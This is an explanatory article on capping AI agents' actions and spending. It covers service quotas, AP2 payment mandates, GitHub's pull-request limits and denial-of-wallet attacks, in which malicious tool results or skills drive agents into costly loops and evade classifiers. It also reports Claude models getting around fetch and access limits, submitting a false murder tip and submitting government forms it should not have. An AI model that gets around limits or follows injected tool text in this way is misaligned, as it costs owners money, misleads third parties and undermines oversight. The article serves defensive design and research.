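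A Google account that exceeds a sending limit can't send new messages for up to 24 hours. Google counts messages from the account's aliases and from anyone with delegated access to the mailbox toward the limit. An agent that shares a sales manager's mailbox could therefore stop the manager from emailing customers for up to a day. Giving the agent its own account avoids this, but also lets it use a full sending allowance by itself.

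### The worst day with ordinary accounts

In 2025, GitHub generally let a user make up to 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour to create content through its API. This content includes comments, bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The social network X allowed 2,400 posts a day, divided into smaller limits for each half hour.

Card limits vary more. In 2025, Stripe, a payments company that lets businesses issue their own cards, applied a limit of $500 a day if the business set none. An ordinary credit card may let an agent spend the whole credit line in one purchase.

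| Account | Most that the quota permits in a day |
|---|---|
| Gmail, paid | E-mails to 2,000 different outsiders |
| GitHub | About 12,000 comments, bug reports or pull requests |
| X | 2,400 posts |
| Stripe card with the default limit | $500 of purchases |

A single script could do all of this after a few model calls costing well under a dollar, so a spending cap on the run would not prevent it.

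In practice, the companies also look for spam and would probably suspend an account that behaved like this within the day. But an agent that stays well below the limits may attract no attention, and the allowances renew. If it e-mailed 500 new outside recipients a day, a quarter of what Google permits, it would reach 15,000 people in 30 days.

### Spending limits inside a payment

In some payment schemes for agents, the permission to pay includes the limit. One such scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In AP2, the permission is a *mandate*, a digital document signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives the mandate can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

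In the version Google announced, if the user is present, the shop signs a list of the items and their price, and the user checks the list and signs it too. This kind of mandate covers one purchase, and the agent can't add an item or accept a higher price afterwards because the signatures would no longer match.

A user who will be away during the purchase signs the conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most $200 in total, bought before Friday. The agent then looks for an offer that meets them. The card network and issuer learn from a separate mandate that an agent is involved, and the issuer can still decline the payment. The agent cannot spend more than $200, but it could still pay $200 for tickets that another site sells for $120.

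As *ActWithin* notes, an AP2 user can also limit the total and the number of payments. A limit on the total is harder to check. The signature proves that the user agreed to spend $300, but not how much the agent has already spent. Suppose three shops each receive a valid mandate with a $300 total, and each sells the agent $250 worth of goods. The user pays $750 unless a company that handles all three payments keeps the running total and refuses the second and third.

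A card issuer can enforce one limit on an agent's spending across every shop that takes the card. Before each sale, the shop asks the issuer for approval. The issuer checks the price against the amount left on the card and, if there is enough, sets the money aside until the shop collects it, much as a host reserves the cost of a model call. The final charge can still exceed the approved amount, for example when a restaurant adds a tip.

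In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that replace the card number with a token tied to one agent, so the user can restrict or cancel that agent's access without cancelling the card. Stripe introduced a token that works with only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set date.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate for a list of items | User and shop, by signing | Shop and payment companies | One purchase |
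| AP2 mandate with conditions | User, by signing in advance | Shop and payment companies | One purchase, or a total if someone keeps count |
| Stripe's token for one seller | User, by approving the payment | Stripe | Payments to that seller |
| Limit on a card used only by the agent | Card's owner | Issuer | All purchases on that card |

A card issuer usually receives the shop's name and the amount, but not the list of items. A $500 card limit would therefore let an agent buy $500 worth of the wrong printer ink. A signed list would let the user catch that mistake, but they would have to read it before every purchase. A separate card with a low monthly limit is probably enough for routine supplies, while a signed list makes more sense for a flight or a laptop.

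### How GitHub responded to agents

Agents have also led platforms to change their limits. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, published GitHub's figures on traffic growth. Users merged 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and 90 million in March 2026. Commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, rose from 389 million to 1.4 billion a month. In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it was preparing for thirty times its existing scale, and it linked the change to agents.

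More pull requests also mean more work for maintainers, the people who run a project and review what others submit. GitHub (2026) responded in June with an optional limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. The announcement mentions repeated low-quality contributions but not AI, though Digital Today, a Korean news site, connects the limit to the spread of generative AI.

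The limit applies to the number of pull requests open at one time, so if a project allows three, an agent can still submit a hundred in a day by closing each one before it opens the next. Drafts don't count toward the limit. Even so, it keeps the review queue short, which is what maintainers need. Users with permission to change the project directly are exempt, and a company's coding agent often has that permission, so the limit doesn't protect an owner from their own agent.

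In August 2026, GitHub began letting organisations apply a pull request limit to all their projects from one place (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Moraes and Wolf's earlier *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) listed a similar cap on open bug reports among GitHub's plans.

GitHub lets maintainers limit each user's open pull requests to any number from 1 to 1,000 and exempt people they trust. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a message to the managers of the open-source mapping program GRASS, Choinière (2026) explains a decision not to exempt anyone unless contributors complained, so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. As a result, a trusted contributor with several unrelated fixes may have to wait.

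The new limit did not solve GitHub's capacity problem. In August, Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that a new traffic peak had caused capacity failures and an outage. The limit on pull requests doesn't restrict commits, and a lower limit would have blocked useful work. Projects had accepted the 90 million pull requests in March, so these requests were not simply spam.

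GitHub's *Changelog* (2025) announced an earlier quota of 100,000 repositories (project folders) per owner, partly to keep the site's infrastructure healthy. An agent that created 500 an hour would take more than eight days to reach it, which is longer than most owners would want to wait for the agent to be stopped.

### Limits that fit the service, not the owner

Google says it limits Gmail use to keep its systems healthy and accounts safe. It doesn't base the limits on how much a particular customer can afford to lose. If a mistaken e-mail could cost a company up to $10 per recipient in refunds and lost business, reaching Google's limit of 2,000 recipients a day could cost up to $20,000. An owner who could tolerate a loss of $500 a day would need a daily cap of 50 recipients.

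The quota can also rise without any change to the agent. A Workspace trial account can email up to 500 different external recipients a day. Google raises the limit to 2,000 once the customer has moved to a paid plan and paid $100 in total, though the increase can take up to 75 days. In the example, this raises the possible daily loss from $5,000 to $20,000. An agent with access to ten such mailboxes could cause ten times that loss.

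An owner should set a cap in the host that is lower than the service's quota and treat the quota as a backstop. The host's cap should count recipients and can differ by task. An agent that confirms appointments might need 200 recipients a day, while one that answers complaints might need 20.

Reaching a service's limit is weak evidence that an agent has gone wrong. *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes twenty agent sessions that shared one free account on the code host GitLab. The account kept hitting its rate limit, but the developer traced the problem and found that the agents were not to blame. If each agent has its own account, the service's records show which one used the allowance, but the owner has more passwords to protect and a larger combined allowance to worry about.

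An agent may also try to get around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. Still, an agent that reaches the limit on one mailbox might try another if it has the password, so the owner should give it only the accounts it needs.

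### One false tip

Even a well-chosen numerical limit doesn't distinguish serious actions from trivial ones. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

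The police learned of this from Anthropic in October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. If the site had forwarded it, detectives might have spent days on a false lead, or a victim's family might have had false hope.

No ordinary quota would have prevented this single submission, because any limit that lets people use the form must allow at least one. A cap of ten forms a day in Anthropic's own software would have allowed it too, yet ten newsletter sign-ups would have had far less potential for harm. In a separate set of security tests, one uploaded file did damage in many places. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that malware from one model ran on 15 systems.

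The spam label kept the false tip away from detectives, but an owner can't rely on every site to filter out an agent's mistakes. A more convincing tip might have got through, and a filter strict enough to catch it might also have discarded a real witness's message.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations. This amounts to a cap of zero on contact with real websites, and it works no matter how serious a single action might be. It also makes the tests less realistic, since a copy of a website may not have the same errors, pop-ups and delays as the original. A company whose agent books travel or orders supplies can't use this solution because the agent has to reach real sites.

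Such a company can set different rules for different kinds of action. It might let the agent read any page but submit forms only on a list of approved sites, and require a person to approve any other submission. That rule would have stopped the false tip unless someone approved it. The list takes work to maintain, and an agent that often deals with new suppliers will spend a lot of time waiting for approval.

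The host has to enforce the rule, because an instruction may not be enough. Fortune also describes a Claude model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A host can block the browser from sending form data to sites that are not on the list. Some websites use the same kind of request for a harmless search, so the owner will have to add exceptions for those sites as the agent runs into them.

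## Attacks that make an agent spend its owner's money

An outsider who controls something an agent reads, such as the results of a search tool, can run up the agent's bill without stealing an API key. The text can lead the agent into useless steps, and the owner pays for every one. Researchers call this *denial of wallet*. A cap limits the loss, but an attacker can use up the cap deliberately, which stops the agent for everyone who shares it.

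### From cloud functions to agents

Attacks that run up a victim's bill are older than AI agents. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 post by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing. In *Denial of Wallet* (2021), Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined the newer term, "denial of wallet", as "forced financial exhaustion". They were writing about serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs small pieces of code on demand and charges for each use. When a site receives a flood of requests that could knock an ordinary server offline, a serverless platform can start more copies of the code, which keeps the site up but charges its owner for the extra usage.

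Kelly and colleagues also showed that such attacks could get past denial-of-service defences. An attacker who sends one request a second, each costing the owner a tenth of a cent, can run up a bill of about $2,600 in 30 days without flooding the service with requests.

One misleading tool result can lead an agent to make dozens of paid model calls, so the attacker doesn't have to send a request for each charge. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software security risks, covers this in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which applies the term to any application that allows excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, whether the harm is a large bill, a slow service or a stolen copy of the model's behaviour. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list, with more emphasis on unequal costs and on draining reasoning models.

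That ranking doesn't show how often anyone attacks agents this way. Unlike a thief with a stolen key, who gets free use of a model, a denial-of-wallet attacker may gain nothing beyond harming the victim. I expect most attackers to be people who want to hurt or extort the owner, or tool sellers who charge by the call.

### Three ways to inflate a bill

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner has already connected the agent to an outside service, such as a document search. The attacker controls what the service returns but can't change the user's request, the host's settings or the budget. The results have the right format and look relevant. A list of approved tools gives no protection, because the service is already on it.

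The attacker can add to the bill in three ways:

- Longer input: extra text in a tool result stays in the history, so the owner pays for it again on every later call.
- Longer output: the result prompts the model to write more than the task needs.
- More turns: the result suggests that the answer is still incomplete, so the agent keeps calling tools.

Zhang and colleagues showed the effect on input by adding 400 tokens of padding to a search result. When only the first result was padded, each of the next three calls was 404 to 407 tokens longer than in a normal session. When all the results were padded, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent still completed the task, so a user who saw only the answer had no reason to complain.

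An attacker adds the most to the owner's bill by making the agent take more turns. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices without caching, 1,000 tokens of padding in the first result add about 20 cents over 50 calls. An extra 1,000 tokens of output cost 2 cents to write and about 20 cents to resend. In the earlier example of a growing history, running the agent for 100 calls instead of 50 adds almost $23.

### Why a limit on each reply isn't enough

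Developers can cap the length of each model reply, but that doesn't cap the number of replies. If each reply can have at most M tokens and the agent makes n calls, then

total output ≤ n × M

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on agents limited to 16,384 output tokens per reply. They changed the text that tool servers showed to agents, so that an agent had to make several long tool calls before it received the real result. Across six models, average output ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, although no single reply exceeded the limit. Six replies of the maximum length would total 98,304 tokens, or $1.97 at Opus 5.5's output price. The limit also doesn't cap input tokens.

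Shortening each step has the same weakness. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, gave agents malicious tools whose instructions sent them from one tool to the next and back to the first. They then applied a method that shortens the model's reasoning at each step. In the worst case, the attack still multiplied token use by 15, because the extra tokens came from extra calls.

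A limit on the whole session bounds the cost. But when Zhou and colleagues capped total tokens or tool calls, the attack still worked on most models, which used as much of the allowance as they could. An owner who sets a $10 cap for tasks that usually cost $2 could lose close to $10 on each one.

### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models, using normal tasks and several forms of attack. They had list prices for 69 attack sessions and nine normal ones. The attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the normal sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most.

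The normal sessions had a different task, so the ratio of the two costs isn't reliable. In a separate test, normal and attack sessions did the same four-turn job, and the attack sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more. Fixing the number of turns prevented the attacker from prolonging the session, its most powerful method, which suggests that most of the $3.40 came from extra turns. Some models also stopped early on their own. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two turns.

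The study's most striking number, 14,293, isn't a cost multiple at all. It is the highest value of

total input over the session ÷ input of the first call

This ratio grows in any long session. The earlier example starts with 2,000 tokens and sends 7.63 million over 100 calls, so it would score about 3,800 even without an attacker. Normal sessions in the study scored up to 209. The ratio also doesn't account for output, prices or the discount for cached text.

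Other studies report much smaller multiples, but they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens, in a simulator. Their largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The multiple is high partly because the normal output was so short. At Opus 5.5's price, the longer output would cost $1.15.

Lee and colleagues added 14 malicious tools to a coding agent that already had 44 ordinary ones, and measured its total token use, averaged over seven coding problems. Average use rose 142-fold with the model MiniMax-M2, to 6.5 million tokens, and 101-fold with GLM-4.6, to 33.8 million. In a simpler agent without the shortened reasoning, the increase never exceeded 15-fold.

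In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a malicious skill in the personal assistant OpenClaw. A skill is an add-on with instructions for a particular job, and this one made the agent complete several rounds of pointless verification before delivering a result. The first version of the paper reported a 6- to 7-fold increase in tokens, and the revised version reports a 3- to 16-fold increase in input across three models. Some models wrote short scripts to produce the text the skill required, which reduced their output, but they still had to reread the growing history.

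| Study | What the attacker controls | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from an approved tool | A session's total input and its first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text from a tool server | Output under attack and normal output | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 of an agent's 58 tools | All tokens under attack and in normal use | 142 |
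| Dong and Lu | An installed skill | Input under attack and in a normal request | 16 |

These ratios can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies also used different models, tasks and agents. Even within one study, a higher ratio can mean a smaller loss. In Dong and Lu's tests, the strongest attack raised the list-price cost of a request about 15-fold on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2 cents to 29 cents. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was only about 5-fold, but the cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent didn't return the right answer. A more useful measure for an owner is how many dollars one session could cost before something stops it.

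### Why the owner may not notice

Checking the final answer often misses the attack. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B made a long chain of calls and still answered correctly in 96% of queries under attack, while its normal success rate was 98%. The researchers also asked models to monitor themselves and ran two safety classifiers on the full records. These methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the text was neither offensive nor obviously off topic.

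Some attacks also make a model's answers less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on science questions barely changed for most models, but accuracy on a set of programming problems fell below 10% for three models.

What the user sees also depends on the interface. Dong and Lu note that a chat window may show the repeated tool calls, while a terminal may show only short progress messages. A scheduled job may show nothing until someone reads the usage records. An owner who runs a model on their own machines won't get a bill for tokens, but other work on those machines will slow down. It ran at about half its normal speed in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

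High usage doesn't prove that anyone attacked the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with e-mail and chat accounts that fell into wasteful conversational loops and responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no end condition.

### Four checks before the next call

Zhang and colleagues put their defence in the host, just before it sends a tool result back to the model. The host makes four checks and stops the session if any fails. The table gives their middle setting.

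| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in one turn and 50,000 in a session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is above 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | Five turns in a row, three calls in one turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | 10 cents |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, middle and relaxed settings of the checks, which stopped all 41 at every setting. The growth check usually acted first, by the second or third turn. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences that an attacker who knows the limits might use. The checks stopped those too, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents. In 25 live attacks, the checks stopped 23 sessions, and a provider's limit on message size had already stopped the other two.

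The results were worse for legitimate work. The growth check alone raised only two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs, but the limit of five tool turns in a row interrupted every job in a set of 60 legitimate ones that needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then applied that limit only when the history was growing suspiciously, which removed those interruptions without letting any recorded attack through. The 10-cent cap still stopped seven of the 60 jobs.

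In another test, a fixed cap of 10 cents cut off 9 of 24 legitimate jobs, each with nine of its ten steps done. A second schedule allowed 13 cents and then 16, but only after the host had confirmed progress. Under this schedule, 22 jobs finished, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. The higher limit alone could explain the gain, so the test doesn't show that checking progress helped. Still, tying extra money to confirmed progress is sensible, because a malicious tool can falsely report progress but can't easily fake the host's own check.

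The host can also cut costs by shortening the agent's history. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all old tool results, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries of facts that the host wrote by fixed rules, without another model call. On tasks where the agent didn't need the old results, keeping them cost 21% to 30% more than summarising them, and deleting them saved only slightly more than summarising. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents whose old results were deleted completed two with each. Summaries are the better choice, but they don't limit how many more calls the agent makes, so the host still needs the other checks.

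Owners can't rely on tools having built-in limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, only one limited cost, and none had all four. Some operators may set limits outside the code, which this audit couldn't detect. The maintainers of the protocol's Python kit told the researchers that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. I think they are right, since an attacker who controls a tool server could remove its safeguards.

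### Budgets that a restart doesn't renew

*Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, tests a fuller defence, built on the gateway that reserves the maximum cost of each call. The host divides a job into subtasks before it starts and gives each a single token budget, which a restart doesn't renew. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result in the business's own records and passes only a short summary to the next subtask.

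The researchers tested this on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The table shows the strongest form of each attack on the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, the model used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of tasks.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Reduction | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
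| One huge tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The defence works best against huge results. It saved little against the attack with false errors, which had added only about 39,000 tokens. Against lasting padding, it saved about 62,000 tokens per task, worth 25 cents at Opus 5.5's input price, but 14 more tasks in every 100 failed. That trade benefits the owner only if a completed task is worth less than about $1.80.

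Recovery after the budget runs out matters even more. Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of each job's tokens for at most three attempts to resume. Before each attempt, the host builds a new history from facts it has confirmed and leaves out the suspect text. Across all attack strengths, this raised task success from 21% to 58% for lasting padding, from 23% to 64% for huge results and from 31% to 55% for false errors. The attempts used less than 40% of the reserved tokens. Extra tokens would probably have helped much less if the agent had resumed with the attacker's text still in its history.

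This method suits work such as refunds and bookings, where a developer can list the steps in advance and the host can look up whether each one happened. It would be hard to apply to open-ended research, because no database records whether the agent has found enough.

### When the cap becomes the target

Without recovery, the defence left most of the tasks under attack unfinished. This problem remains with any hard cap, because the cap limits the cost of an attack by stopping the task. A lower cap protects more of the owner's money but makes the task easier for an attacker to stop. If a task normally costs 9 cents and its cap is 10, an attacker needs to add only a little over a cent of waste to stop it.

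When all customers share a spending cap, one attacker can cut off service for everyone. Suppose a shop's support agent handles 2,000 conversations a day at 2.5 cents each, for a total of $50, under a daily cap of $500. If a malicious customer can make a conversation cost $3.40, about 147 such conversations will use up the cap and shut out every other customer until midnight. Capping each conversation at 10 cents raises the number needed to 5,000, which a script could still generate.

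A separate budget for each user contains this attack. If each account may use $1 a day, one attacker can take only 0.2% of the shared cap. To exhaust it, the attacker needs

shared cap ÷ budget per account = 500 accounts

This protection is weak if anyone can open accounts for free. The shop can limit all new accounts to a shared $100 a day and keep the other $400 for established customers. Someone with hundreds of new accounts could then use up that $100 and block other new customers, but not established ones. A genuine customer with a long problem may also reach the $1 limit, so the host should pass that conversation to a member of staff.

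Per-user budgets don't contain an attack that comes through a tool. If someone takes over the shop's parcel-tracking service, every customer who asks about a parcel gets the inflated results and uses up their own budget. To contain this attack, the host needs a budget for each tool. It can deduct from the tracking service's budget for each model call that requests the service, and for the service's results each time they go back to the model.

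Suppose tracking normally costs $5 a day and the shop caps it at $20. If each affected conversation stops at 10 cents, the host will block the service after about 200 such conversations. The host can then remove the service's results from open conversations and tell the model that tracking is unavailable. The shop loses $20 and tracking for the day, but customers can still return goods or change an address. Mohammadi's simulation supports using separate limits like this, since a limit on each workflow protected the healthy one from the faulty one.

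The host can't always tell which tool caused a charge. It can count exactly how often it resends a tool's text, but that text may persuade the agent to call a different tool. One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks passed the agent between three tools on the same server. A budget for each supplier, covering all its tools, would have caught that attack. If the text sends the agent to another supplier's tool, the host may block the wrong one, so someone should read the record of the conversation before switching either tool back on.
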